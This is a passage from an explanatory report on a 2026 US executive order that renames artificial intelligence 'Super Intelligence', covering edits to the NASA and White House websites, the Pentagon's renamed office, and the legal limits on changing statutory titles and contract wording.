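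The old definition, in Section 238(g), would have looked odd under the new title. Four of its five parts describe AI as an "artificial system" of some kind. Replacing "artificial intelligence" throughout the page would not have changed that phrase, so NASA would still have been describing Super Intelligence as artificial. Section 9401(3) uses "machine-based system" instead.

The two definitions overlap heavily, but section 238(g), for example, counts "a set of techniques" as AI, while section 9401(3) covers only systems. The edit to this page therefore changed slightly more than the name.

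In late November, the definition in NASA's *What is Super Intelligence?* still began with "Artificial intelligence", as it should, since Congress chose the term. In the second sentence, NASA shortened Congress's "Artificial intelligence systems" to "AI systems". Changing this to "SI systems" would be a bad idea because the definition would then start with one term and continue with another, though under a strict reading of the order, a paraphrase on a website should arguably use "SI".

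The definition also means the page has to mention the old name. Government officials did so more openly before the order. According to Cowing, Michael Kratsios opened his prepared remarks at the UN with "superintelligence, formerly known as AI". The text then used "super intelligence" nine times in 573 words.

Most of the other changes on the NASA page look like substitutions of "super intelligence" or "SI" for "AI". The page describes "SI tools" as having a wide range of uses and decision support (software that weighs possible outcomes) as a "method of super intelligence". It also includes the standard textbook diagram of AI, with deep learning as a circle inside machine learning, but the large outer circle is labeled "Super Intelligence".

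The editors missed a few uses of "AI". The description attached to one icon still reads "Icon representing AI decision support". Software reads such descriptions aloud, mainly for blind visitors, who may hear "AI" where sighted visitors see only the new term. The file name of the picture at the top also contains "ai", though few visitors will see it.

A bigger problem is that the page's explanation doesn't fit its title. NASA describes super intelligence as computers handling complicated work that usually takes a person's reasoning, judgment or creativity. That is a reasonable short description of AI, but it doesn't explain what is "super" about it, because it only describes computers doing what people normally do.

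### The version for children

NASA has a second explainer, for students in grades 5 to 8. The original, *What is AI?* (2025), called artificial intelligence a technology that gives computers "'thinking' abilities similar to humans". Its opening survives in an unofficial copy of NASA's news feed. By mid-November 2026 the student page, like the first explainer, was headed *What is Super Intelligence?*, and it began the same sentence with "Super intelligence, or SI".

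The title fits the student page even less well than the adult page, because a twelve-year-old is likely to take "super" literally. The student page describes a rover that steers around rocks and software that counts tarps on damaged roofs. These are useful, but probably not what a child would expect from the title.

The new version doesn't mention the term "AI". Its "Words to Know" list explains "autonomous" and "citizen scientist", but not that "SI" is what students' teachers, textbooks and parents call AI. The page therefore follows the order's ban on acknowledging the old term more closely than the adult page does, but is less useful to a child with a school assignment on artificial intelligence.

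The substitutions extend to technical terms, with "generative AI" becoming "generative SI". Martin Garcia, who gives the students advice about learning to code, appears as "SI Adoption and Innovation Lead" at NASA's Johnson Space Center. It is unclear whether NASA formally changed his job title or only the caption.

The two pages used to have different titles, "What is Artificial Intelligence?" and "What is AI? (Grades 5-8)". Their headings are now the same, so a teacher looking for the children's version can no longer identify it by its heading.

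### Why a database is harder to edit than a press release

A writer can replace the words in a press release and fix the grammar, and anyone who knows both names will understand the new version. In a digital system, the same words may also be an identifier, a name that one piece of software uses to find something in another. Software that looks for an exact string of characters won't match a different string, even if both mean the same thing.

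NASA's website runs on WordPress, a common publishing system that gives each page a number. The adult explainer is number 655769, which can stay the same because it contains no words. NASA changed the words in the page's public address to match the new title. Libraries and schools that had linked to the old address then depended on a redirect, an instruction that sends visitors from an old address to a new one. Those links work only as long as NASA keeps the redirect, which leaves the old name in the system.

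Search is more difficult because most people will keep typing "AI". A basic search engine returns pages that contain the words in the query, so it would find the adult explainer, whose definition still includes the old term, but could miss the student page. NASA can fix this by configuring its search engine to treat "AI" and "SI" as synonyms.

However, "SI" already has other meanings at NASA. Cowing pointed out that it is the standard abbreviation for the International System of Units, the modern metric system. It also stands for "science instrument", as in the Hubble Space Telescope's SI C&DH, which handles commands and data for its instruments. If a search engine simply treated "SI" and "AI" as synonyms, people searching for AI would also get pages about metric units and Hubble hardware.

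Units matter at NASA, which lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after one program supplied thruster data in US customary units to another that expected metric ones. A person can nearly always tell from context whether "SI" refers to the units or to super intelligence, but context is much less help to a search engine or a script that sorts documents by keyword.

Automatic replacement has its own traps:

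- A careless search for the letters "ai" also finds "air", "rain" and "maintain". Matching only the capitalized whole word avoids this, but it still changes quotations and the titles of published papers.
- "An AI tool" becomes "an SI tool", which is fine. "An artificial intelligence tool" becomes "an super intelligence tool", so the program has to correct the article too.
- Words inside a picture are not text as far as the computer is concerned. Someone has to redraw the picture.
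- Nobody can search and replace a recording. The page for NASA's podcast episode *AI at NASA* (2026) has the old term in its address, in a picture of a computer chip and in the title of the guest, the acting chief data and AI officer. Even if NASA changed all three, he would still be talking about artificial intelligence. (The episode predates the order, so NASA can presumably leave it alone as a historical record.)

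A mistake in a database could cause practical problems as well as embarrassment. Suppose NASA kept its inventory of AI tools in a table with a column called "ai_tool_name", and another program used that column to prepare a monthly report. If an employee renamed the column "si_tool_name", the program might stop working, or it might keep running and report that NASA had no such tools. The second error would be worse because people might not notice it.

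The safe way to rename a database column is to add a second column, keep both up to date, switch every program to the new one, and then delete the old one. The edits may take an afternoon, but finding all the programs that depend on the column can take months. Changing only the label people see on the screen would be much less work. That is probably enough to comply, since a column name inside a database isn't obviously one of the documents the order covers.

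Names of programs and software are even harder to change because people outside NASA use them. One NASA research program is called Foundational Artificial Intelligence for the Moon and Mars, or FAIMM. Changing the full name would turn the acronym into FSIMM, and scientists who had cited the program would have to explain that the two were the same. NASA and IBM also offer Prithvi, an open-source AI model for analyzing images of the Earth. NASA can edit its own articles about Prithvi, but not the instructions in copies that other people have downloaded.

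Many names don't need to change. For example, the Perseverance rover steers with software called AutoNav, and "AI" appears only in descriptions of the software, not in its name. The rover had done 88% of its driving on Mars by itself, according to NASA's page from December 2025.

### A notice from before the order

One of NASA's edits unnecessarily applied the new term to a notice that predates it. As of 24 October, NASA's *Digital Transformation (DT)*, a list of articles and notices, included an amendment to a call for research proposals in atmospheric science. The amendment's title mentions "the use of Generative SI", but it is dated 16 September, six days before Trump announced the term at the UN.

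NASA almost certainly changed the title later without changing the date. *A.14 Atmosphere Several Corrections* (2026), a summer notice about the same call, reported that NASA had added a section called "Use of Generative AI". A scientist who reads the amendment and then searches the call for "Generative SI" might find nothing, unless NASA has also renamed the section.

This matters more than the wording of an explainer because applicants have to follow the rules in a funding call, including those on using generative AI to write a proposal. A historian who trusted the date would also wrongly conclude that NASA was using the term before the president announced it. A short note giving the date of the edit would prevent this.

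NASA staff may have chosen this notice because applicants were probably still using it, as the amendment also concerned a delayed deadline. Of the eight other items on the list, seven still had "AI" in their titles and the eighth was about FAIMM. An automatic replacement would have changed more of them, so NASA staff appear to have been working by hand in October, starting with pages in current use.

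### What the work costs, and what NASA might gain

If NASA had 10,000 pages to check by hand (an invented figure) and each took five minutes, the job would take one person about 830 hours, or roughly 21 weeks. An agency with a budget in the tens of billions of dollars could easily afford that. Changing databases and fixing broken links could easily cost more than the editing, and would take engineers away from other work.

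NASA's public explanation, a notice on the adult explainer, says only that the agency "is working to update its communications to incorporate the term", and ends with "as directed". NASA does not argue there that the new name is clearer or more accurate, or mention cost. This is not much of an answer for an employee worried about scientific accuracy, although an agency that has to follow the order may see little point in defending it.

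Employees who worry about clarity can also point to a May 2023 audit (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2023). According to FedScoop, a government technology news site, the auditors found that NASA had three slightly different definitions of AI and that staff relied on their own understanding of the term. FedScoop reported that this made it harder to classify and track AI tools and spending, and increased the risk of cyber threats.

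A second name for the same tools could make that worse, since anyone adding up NASA's spending on AI will now have to search for both names. But the auditors complained mainly about definitions, and the order might help with those. If every NASA office adopted the definition in section 9401(3), as the explainer has, the agency would have one definition instead of three, although it could have done this without renaming anything.

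## The Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office

The Pentagon went further than NASA by renaming an office. On 13 November 2026, 45 days after Trump signed the order, it announced that its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) had become the Department of War Super Intelligence Office (SIO). Trump gave the Defense Department the secondary name "Department of War" in 2025.

The Navy had already changed its wording by then. *A ‘super’ rebrand* (Simkins, 2026) reported on 23 October that the Navy had that week become one of the first services to require "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". For three weeks, the Navy was therefore supposed to avoid a term still in the name of the Pentagon's main AI office.

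### What the office does

The office supplies AI and data tools to the rest of the military. Its best-known program is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) described Maven as the Pentagon's flagship AI platform for command and control, following events on a battlefield and combining intelligence from different sources. The military's use of Maven has surged in 2026, largely because the department's leaders decided to make it a program of record, a permanent program with its own place in the budget.

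The office also runs the War Data Platform, which supplies data to the department's staff and software. A third program, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million people secure versions of popular language models. The trade site Breaking Defense reported that GenAI.mil was one of seven "Pace-Setting Projects" that the Pentagon's early 2026 AI strategy assigned to the office.

### What the Pentagon changed

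Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), a close restatement of the Pentagon's press release, lists the changes:

- The office has a new name and a new logo.
- Its main web address is now si.mil. It used to be ai.mil.
- Its social media accounts are now "DoW SIO" on LinkedIn and @SIODoW on X.
- Its mission is to enable an "SI-First" military.

The last of these is a straight substitution. When the Pentagon moved the office within the department in 2025, a defense official told the trade site MeriTalk that the move was the next step in an "AI-first push".

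The order asked the Pentagon only to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the office's name, which would have produced the clumsy "Chief Digital and Super Intelligence Office". The Pentagon also dropped "Chief Digital", the part of the name that covered everything other than AI.

The Pentagon formed the office by merging several older bodies, which DefenseScoop listed as the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Defense Digital Service, the office of the chief data officer, and the Advana and Maven programs. The Defense Digital Service was a team of technologists who fixed the department's software, and Advana was a platform for bringing together its data. Neither was mainly about AI, so an employee who wants help with a messy database might well not think to ask the Super Intelligence Office.

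Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, called the change "a clear signal" of where the department is going and said the office would "harness the full power of sovereign Super Intelligence" to achieve military superiority. Under the order's definition, this means the Pentagon will use American AI. Readers who know the older meaning of superintelligence could easily take it as an announcement that the Pentagon has a superintelligence or is building one.

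Stanley also said, "We have moved beyond experimental prototypes." That was already true of Maven before November. Stanley led Project Maven, the program's earlier form, in 2021 and 2022, and even then its job was to get working algorithms to the military. His statement fairly describes the office's progress over several years, but it doesn't explain why the office was renamed that week.

The Pentagon said that existing operational programs, solicitations (invitations to companies to bid for work) and defense partnerships would continue "uninterrupted under the new banner". Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) described this as a change to the name, not the mission.

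The two programs Newsroom America mentions, Maven and the War Data Platform, were easy to carry over because neither has "AI" in its name. GenAI.mil, which Newsroom America doesn't mention, would be harder because "AI" is in its web address.

### What to call Cameron Stanley

Before the renaming, Stanley was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. The office took its name from that position, and people used "CDAO" for both. "Super Intelligence Office" refers only to the office, so its head no longer has an obvious title.

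The coverage suggests that the Pentagon didn't announce a new title for Stanley. Newsroom America quotes him by name alone, which is unusual for an official in a press release about his own office. Military AI calls him the Pentagon's "top AI official", and Vincent describes him as the person who oversees the office. If the Pentagon had publicized a new title, at least one of these sources would probably have used it.

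"Chief Super Intelligence Officer" is the most likely title. Military AI, citing a GovCIO Media & Research report, wrote that the Treasury, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and State departments had already retitled their chief AI officers as chief SI officers. The State Department's change matches its cable, which reportedly covers official titles.

The titles below Stanley's have the same problem. An earlier version of the office's website, CDAO's *Leadership*, listed nine officials. Six had some version of "Chief Digital & AI Officer" in their titles: Stanley, his principal deputy Andrew Mapes, and four deputies responsible for warfighting, intelligence, enterprise (department-wide) tools and policy. The titles of the other three, the chief of staff and the directors of Maven and the War Data Platform, contained neither "AI" nor "artificial intelligence" and could have stayed as they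 were.

Vincent found that by late November the leadership page on si.mil listed only Stanley's and Mapes's positions. The other seven entries were gone, including the three that needed no new title.

### Who runs Maven?

The Pentagon had said the change would reach its digital systems, enterprise applications and component headquarters "over the coming weeks". The website is the only part with much public evidence of progress. Vincent reported on 24 November, 11 days after the announcement, that the office had been changing the site's design and contents in stages, and that the redesign had removed basic details about the office's priorities and structure.

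The most important missing name is Colonel Molly Solsbury, whom the old page listed as Maven's program director. She had been in the job only since the summer. An anonymous source told Vincent that she no longer held it and suggested that several other senior posts were empty. Pentagon spokespersons wouldn't confirm who was running Maven or describe the office's other senior positions.

The renaming may not have caused any of this. The order requires agencies to change a term but doesn't require them to remove officials' names. The posts may be vacant because of ordinary turnover, and the page may be short because the office hasn't finished it after only 11 days. But an unfinished page doesn't explain why the spokespersons wouldn't answer a direct question.

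Savan Kong, the department's first chief experience officer, who now runs an AI startup, told Vincent that new teams normally reorganize, "but who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail". He and others argued that companies, Congress and the troops who use the office's tools need to know who is accountable for those tools. A former military official said secrecy raises the risk that the military will misuse AI.

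Their argument is stronger. The Pentagon has reasons to protect some of its staff, and it could have decided to keep the director of a targeting and intelligence program anonymous. But it had published Solsbury's name, photograph and career history a few months earlier, so it evidently saw no need for anonymity then, and it hasn't explained why it changed its mind.

### Why the Pentagon didn't need Congress

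A department can generally rename what it created itself. The history in the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) shows that the Pentagon set up, replaced and moved its AI office by internal memo:

1. A memo of 27 June 2018 established the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center under the department's chief information officer. Trump signed the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 that August. Section 238 of the act, which also contained the definition of AI that NASA used to use, became the center's basis in law.
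2. On 8 December 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, directed the department to set up the CDAO as the center's "successor organization". It was to report directly to her. The office reached full operations on 1 June 2022, according to Defense News (2022).
3. On 14 August 2025 Steve Feinberg, her successor, moved the office under the under secretary for research and engineering. The office's own notice, CDAO (2025), described the move as "effective immediately".

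Changing the name is a smaller step than any of these. Section 238 gives the Pentagon AI duties that a memo can't remove, which is presumably why Feinberg wrote that his reorganization preserved "statutory responsibilities". But he could decide which office carried them out, and so, it seems, what to call that office. Congress put the Defense Department's own name in law, however, so "Department of War" remains a secondary name unless Congress acts.

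The old title remains in some statutes. The defense act for fiscal year 2024, for example, created a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Governing Council, which the Pentagon can't rename by itself. Someone also has to be the officer the act describes. A memo could easily designate the head of the SIO as that officer, much as Hicks's memo made the CDAO the successor to the older center. Stanley's title on si.mil might then differ from the one in the U.S. Code.

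If Congress disliked the change, it could still set the office's name and place in the hierarchy by law. The same act required the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, to report directly to the secretary. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might consider a similar rule for the CDAO.

The office's place in the hierarchy probably matters more than its name. Feinberg's memo ended the office's direct reporting line to the deputy secretary, which the Congressional Research Service called "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the message to the force was "This isn't a priority." The office's leaders disagree. Mapes told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) in May that the new arrangement had let them move "much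 more quickly".

The Super Intelligence Office ranks lower in the Pentagon hierarchy than the CDAO did in 2022, despite its more impressive name. None of the accounts of the November announcement mentions a new reporting line, more money or new powers.

### Service members and contractors

For most service members, the change will mean new terms for tools they already use. The rules are the same, and an analyst who used Maven on 12 November had the same software on 14 November, though the label on a screen or a training slide may change as the rollout continues.

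The abbreviation "SI" could cause some confusion because it already has a meaning in military intelligence. On classified documents, it stands for "special intelligence", which covers material from intercepted communications, and only people with the right clearance may read a page marked "TOP SECRET//SI". Maven's users work with intelligence all the time, so if a colleague mentions "the SI feed", they may have to ask whether it came from an algorithm or an intercept.

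Readers can normally tell which meaning is intended from where the letters appear, since security markings go at the top and bottom of a page and at the start of a paragraph, but listeners don't have that clue. Writing out "Super Intelligence" would avoid the problem, and the order allows it.

The Pentagon has moved the office's public resources, acquisition pathways and partnership portals to si.mil, so contractors need to update their bookmarks and check that any automatic alerts still work. They should also search for both "AI" and "SI" when looking for new work.

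Suppose a small company that sells software for finding aircraft damage in photographs was preparing a bid for the CDAO in early November. According to the Pentagon, the solicitation is still open on the same terms. The company can keep describing its product as AI because the order binds agencies, not their suppliers, though it may choose to write "SI" to please the officials who read the bid.

A company that works on Maven has a more serious problem if it can't tell who the program director is. A contracting officer can still answer formal questions about its contract, but the program director decides what the program needs next, and a supplier can't try to influence those decisions without knowing whom to talk to. Palantir presumably knows, but a smaller firm hoping to connect its product to Maven may not.

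Neither Newsroom America's account of the announcement nor the reports by Vincent and Military AI give a cost. The visible changes were probably cheap, since the Pentagon controls the .mil domain and doesn't have to buy addresses there. The changes to enterprise applications and component headquarters could cost much more if they involve databases as well as labels, as they did at NASA.

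## Government websites before and after the order

The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), appeared on 29 September under a menu that still read "Lead the World in AI". By 29 October the menu read "Lead the World in SI". Websites are the best public evidence of how fast the wording changed, because anyone can save a dated copy of a web page but outsiders can't see an agency's emails or databases.

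### The White House menu

Inside the Suits loaded the White House home page on 2 October, the day the order appeared in the Federal Register, and again on 5 October. Both times the menu had the old wording and the page didn't contain the words "Super Intelligence". The old menu was still there on 8 October, above the White House's *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century* (2026). The White House's home page (2026) had the new menu by 29 October, so it changed between 9 and 30 days after Trump signed the order.

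White House press releases adopted the new terms at least a few days before the website's menu did. Inside the Suits found that a 4 October statement on the Kyoto Vision, an international text about science, used "super intelligence" and "SI" seven times and never used "AI".

The likely explanation is that a press officer writes each release from scratch, while a menu is part of the template shared by every page on the site, which a different team usually maintains.

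The template also makes old pages unreliable as evidence. Changing one line of it changes the menu on every page, including those from before the order. Someone who opens the September fact sheet today will presumably see "Lead the World in SI" above it and could wrongly conclude that the White House had been consistent from the first day. Checking the original menu requires a copy of the page saved at the time.

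One item in the menu still has the old name. The White House's *President Trump Delivers Remarks to the Reagan National Defense Forum* (2026), a video page from 4 December, has a link labeled "AI.Gov" a few lines below "Lead the World in SI". The label matches the link's address, but the site there has been titled "SI.gov" since October.

### New names for old policies

The fact sheet applied the new term retroactively. According to Inside the Suits, the fact sheet referred to a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" from March 2026, six months before Trump announced the term, and to the previous administration's "SI policies". But it left the title of the administration's 2025 strategy, "America's AI Action Plan", unchanged.

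The fact sheet was a new document, so its own prose had to use the new term. The Action Plan was an older document with its own title, and keeping that title also fit the order. The capitalized name for the framework looks like a title, but anyone who searches for a March document under that name will have trouble finding it. Writing "the March policy framework on SI" would have followed the order without this problem.

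"SI policies" is accurate under the order's definition, though President Biden's officials would not have recognized the phrase.

### AI.gov becomes SI.gov

AI.gov was the administration's AI policy website. On 2 October Inside the Suits counted 45 uses of "AI" there and none of "Super Intelligence". On 29 October the site at the same address had a new title, "SI.gov | America's Super Intelligence Initiatives", and no longer used "AI" anywhere.

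Saved copies are consistent with both observations. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the home page on 8 October, uses "AI" many times, while *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the SI.gov home page on 13 October, does not use the term in its text. The new site was therefore up within two weeks of the signing, though the old address may have kept the old page a little longer.

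The count fell from 45 to zero because the White House put up a different, much shorter page, not because it replaced the terms in the old text. The old page linked to 13 executive orders and 12 fact sheets, and 19 of those 25 documents had "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in their titles. The new page has no such list and leaves out the AI Action Plan, which used to be at the top.

The order allowed all 25 titles to remain unchanged. Eleven of them used the abbreviation "AI", and since the newest document on the list dates from June, the list was presumably the same on 2 October. The White House could have followed the order exactly, replacing "AI" everywhere else on the page, and the count would still have been 11, about a quarter of the original figure.

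Dropping the list got the count to zero, but it made the site less useful. On 8 October, AI.gov listed all of Trump's orders on AI. The new home page shows only three. It presents an order of 23 July 2025, which the old list called "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack", as "The American SI Stack", a name that won't help readers find the text.

The White House also adapted some of the old sentences. The old page described a race "to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The new one opens with "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." Under the order's definition, the country already has Super Intelligence, so it is strange to describe a race for it. The page doesn't define the term, so readers could also take it to mean the race for superintelligence that many people fear AI companies are running.

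### NIST left its framework alone

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) moved faster than the White House. On 2 October, Wiley's lawyers quoted a NIST notice that the agency "is working to update its communications to incorporate the term". A notice on NASA's explainer page has the same wording, so either the agencies worked from a common text or one copied the other.

NIST had already changed its main page on the subject by then. The page, now called *Super intelligence*, dates from June 2017, and NIST last modified it on the afternoon of 30 September, the day after the signing. It has a new address to match the title. NIST also changed the site's alphabetical list of topics, where the subject now comes between "Standards" and "Transportation".

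The menu on that page still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework", a voluntary guide from 2023 that helps organizations find and reduce the risks of their AI systems. Companies cite the framework by name in their policies, so a new title would have made those references harder to follow. NIST also left "artificial-intelligence" in the web address of at least one older page, and "AI" in the description of the picture at the top.

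The same menu lists a harder case, a concept note for an "AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure". The note is a plan for a profile that will explain how to apply the framework to services such as power and water. The order's main clause will apply to the finished profile because it will be a new document, but the profile will also belong to a framework with "AI" in its title. NIST could call it something like "Trustworthy SI in Critical Infrastructure: An AI RMF Profile". That title would be correct, but some readers would wonder whether SI and AI were different things.

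### Project names at the Energy Department

The Energy Department used different terms in its July and October announcements about the Genesis Mission, the administration's program for using AI in science. In July, the full headline of *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) ended with "to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery". On 8 October, the department announced more awards in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). In a second release that morning, *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership* (2026), it promised a "Super Intelligence (SI)-ready scientific workforce".

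The department issued its guidance on the new wording six days later, so its press office had evidently not waited for it.

In her survey of 6 December, Giella noted that the October awards announcement was nonetheless mixed. Half of the 12 Office of Science projects it listed had "AI" in their names. They included AI-extended Interfacial Separations (AXIS) and the Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization (MAESTRO).

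Giella gave this as an example of confusion, but the department had a good reason to leave the names alone. The scientists who proposed the projects presumably named them, probably before the order, which doesn't bind universities or companies anyway. Replacing "AI" would also have changed the acronym AXIS to SXIS. The department used the new term in the headline and summary, which it wrote itself. If it had used "AI" in its own description of the projects, that would be stronger evidence of a lapse.

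### The health department's notice

Giella put the Department of Health and Human Services in the same group. A notice from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the department's medical research agency, helps explain why a department trying to comply can still have both terms on its pages.

NIH published the notice, *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 23 October ("USG" is the US government). The title sounds like rules for using AI, so a scientist might open the notice to find out whether she can use a chatbot to draft a grant application. It explains only that the government is changing the name, and it lists no related announcements that might lead her to the rules.

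NIH took its definition from section 9401(3) with one change. Congress wrote "Artificial intelligence systems", which NIH replaced with "[Super] intelligence systems". NIH's version is honest as well as consistent, because it marks the change with square brackets, as is usual in quotations, and cites the original in a note.

NIH had changed a title too, since the notice refers questions to its "Office of the Chief Super Intelligence Officer".

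The NIH notice uses "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" once each to explain which terms the government is giving up. NIH could hardly have announced the change without naming them, but on a strict reading this breaks the order's ban on acknowledging the old terms. A program that counted words would also record the notice as mixed.

### Speed and compliance

The table gives the last date each page is known to have had the old wording and the first date it is known to have had the new wording.

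| Page | Old wording last seen | New wording first seen | Days from signing to change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST topic page | Before the order | 30 September | 1 at most |
| Energy Department releases on the Genesis Mission | 22 July | 8 October | 9 at most |
| AI.gov home page, later SI.gov | 8 October | 13 October | 9 to 14 |
| White House menu, main item | 8 October | 29 October | 9 to 30 |
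| White House menu, "AI.Gov" link | 4 December | Not yet | More than 66 |

Some of the date ranges are wide because nobody checked the websites every day. The White House, for example, could have changed its main menu item at any time from 9 to 28 October. But all the prominent wording in the table had changed within about a month, which is quick for a government, especially one that had set no deadline.

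Without a deadline, these dates measure speed, not compliance. Even the "AI.Gov" link, after more than two months, breaks no rule about timing.

The choice of pages is another problem. Inside the Suits picked some of the most conspicuous pages in the government, where staff had the strongest reason to hurry, so its selection probably makes the government look faster than it was. Giella was looking for inconsistencies and found them, including on the State Department's Pax Silica page, but those examples probably make the government look more confused than it was. Neither selection shows what share of all federal pages has changed. Estimating that would take a random sample of pages from each agency, with a fresh copy of each page every week or so.

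Counting software can also miss what a visitor sees. The text of SI.gov lists the number of Trump's executive orders on Super Intelligence as 0, presumably because the figure counts up on screen when someone scrolls to it.

A fairer test would cover only what an agency wrote after 29 September, excluding quotations, web addresses and the names of existing projects and documents. Any remaining "AI" would then be decent evidence that someone had forgotten or ignored the order. The headlines and summaries of the Energy Department's two October releases pass this test, as does the White House's Kyoto statement.

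A site can even lower its raw count by making the wrong edits. SI.gov reached zero partly by renaming the 2025 export order, which Executive Order 14434 didn't require and which makes the document harder to find. NIST sensibly kept the title of its risk framework, as Executive Order 14434 allowed, but each appearance of the title adds an "AI" to the count.

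## Laws, contracts and titles that still say "artificial intelligence"

NIST could have renamed its risk framework, but only Congress can change the wording of a statute, by passing another law. So the State Department's exception for legal language, which DiMolfetta and Heckman reported, partly describes a limit that the department could not have removed.

Agencies can change their own regulations, contracts and grants, but not easily. To amend a regulation, an agency usually has to publish a proposal, take public comments and explain its decision, and opponents can then sue. To change a contract, it generally needs the other party's agreement.

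Changing terms also creates a legal risk, because courts often assume that different words in a legal text have different meanings. If an agency switched from "artificial intelligence" to "Super Intelligence" halfway through a set of rules, lawyers could question whether both halves cover the same systems.

### A contract clause with and without the new word

Suppose the State Department hires a company to translate documents, and the contract contains this (invented) clause:

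> The contractor shall not use artificial intelligence, as defined in 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3), on Department records without written approval.

The company wants to use an ordinary translation program. Anyone can look up the definition of artificial intelligence, for example in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*. It covers a machine-based system that makes predictions for a purpose people have set. The program predicts which English sentence best matches a French one, so the company needs approval.

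Suppose an official replaces "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and leaves the rest alone. The clause then relies on a definition that doesn't exist, because section 9401(3) defines only "artificial intelligence". That would give the company an argument, but a poor one, since the citation leads to just one definition and a judge would probably work out what the department meant.

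The company would have a much better argument if the official also deleted the citation, so that the clause banned only the unapproved use of "Super Intelligence". It could then argue that nobody would call its translation program superintelligent. The department would reply that the president's order defines the term, but the order defines it for its own purposes and binds agencies, not contractors. Courts also tend to read unclear wording against whoever wrote it, here the government. An edit meant only to change a name might therefore have exempted the translation program from the clause.

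The safe way to use the new term in a contract is to define "Super Intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence as defined in 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3). Executive Order 14179, Trump's January 2025 order on AI, similarly defines "artificial intelligence" by citing section 9401(3) (Federal Register, 2025). However, the contract definition would include the old term, which the 2026 order tells agencies not to acknowledge "in any applicable setting". A contract presumably isn't such a setting if leaving the term out would make the contract unclear.

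The exemption covers only existing contracts. Wiley's lawyers expect "SI" to appear in solicitations and other procurement documents, so contracting officers will have to write definitions like this regularly.

### Who can rename a chief AI officer?

The cable reportedly tells staff to change official titles but leave legal language alone. These instructions conflict for titles that Congress wrote into law.

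At most agencies the title "chief AI officer" comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, President Biden established the position, and at least 57 agencies had filled it by July 2024. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's main AI order, which had told OMB to require these officers. Three days later, Executive Order 14179 gave OMB 60 days to revise the Biden-era memos on AI.

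The post of Chief AI Officer survived under the replacement memo, M-25-21, which *White House Releases New Policies on Federal Agency AI Use and Procurement* (2025) announced in April 2025. The ACLU (2025) has posted OMB text that requires each agency head to "retain or designate a Chief AI Officer" within 60 days. An agency can give the job to someone it already employs, such as its chief information officer. *OMB issues revised policies on AI use and procurement by federal agencies*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, describes the officer as the agency head's senior adviser on AI.

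OMB could therefore change the title with another memo, and the president could tell it to. Agency heads probably don't need to wait for that, because M-25-21 requires somebody to do the job, and an official called "Chief SI Officer" can do it. The president's order also outranks an OMB memo. The Treasury, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs departments had reportedly retitled their officers by November, which seems fairly safe legally.

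The State Department had reportedly done the same, but a statute sets its chief AI officer's legal title, so only Congress can change it. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024, Section 6303*, an entry in a database of AI laws, quotes the requirement that "There shall be within the Department of State a Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer". Counsel Stack's *22 U.S.C. § 2651a (Organization of Department of State)* shows that Congress added this provision in December 2023.

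The department can still use a different working title, as it has before. The Foreign Service Journal's *State Officials Talk AI on the Hill* (2024) lists Matthew Graviss, who spoke at a Senate hearing in November 2023, as the department's "chief data and AI officer". The law Congress passed a month later lets one person serve as both Chief AI Officer and Chief Data Officer but doesn't combine the titles. By the same logic, the department can put "Chief Super Intelligence Officer" on a business card or web page, but it should use the statutory title in any document where the officer's legal authority matters.

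The definitions also differ. The State Department provision defines AI using section 238(g) of the 2019 defense act, the definition NASA stopped using, while the order defines SI using section 9401(3). An officer who inferred her duties from her new title would therefore arrive at a slightly different job from the one Congress gave her. Hardly anyone would notice in practice, but the difference shows why lawyers don't like to treat the two names as interchangeable.

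The Pentagon falls in between. It created its AI office by internal memo, but Congress has since assigned duties to the office's head by title. For example, a summary by ML Strategies, a consulting firm, describes a defense act that requires the "Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer" to make sure AI budgets include estimates of the data programs need.

| Post | Where the title comes from | Who can change it |
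| --- | --- | --- |
| Chief AI officer at most agencies | OMB memo M-25-21 | OMB or the president; agencies can probably choose a working title |
| Chief AI officer at the State Department | 22 U.S.C. § 2651a(n) | Congress; the department can choose a working title |
| Head of the Pentagon's AI office | Internal memo, then several statutes | The Pentagon for everyday use, Congress for the statutes |

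New bodies are much easier to name. When Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on Truth Social on 4 October, no statute mentioned it, so none prevented him from using that name. According to Inside the Suits, its leaders were to include the director of national intelligence and the head of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for federal employees.

### Each department wrote its own rules

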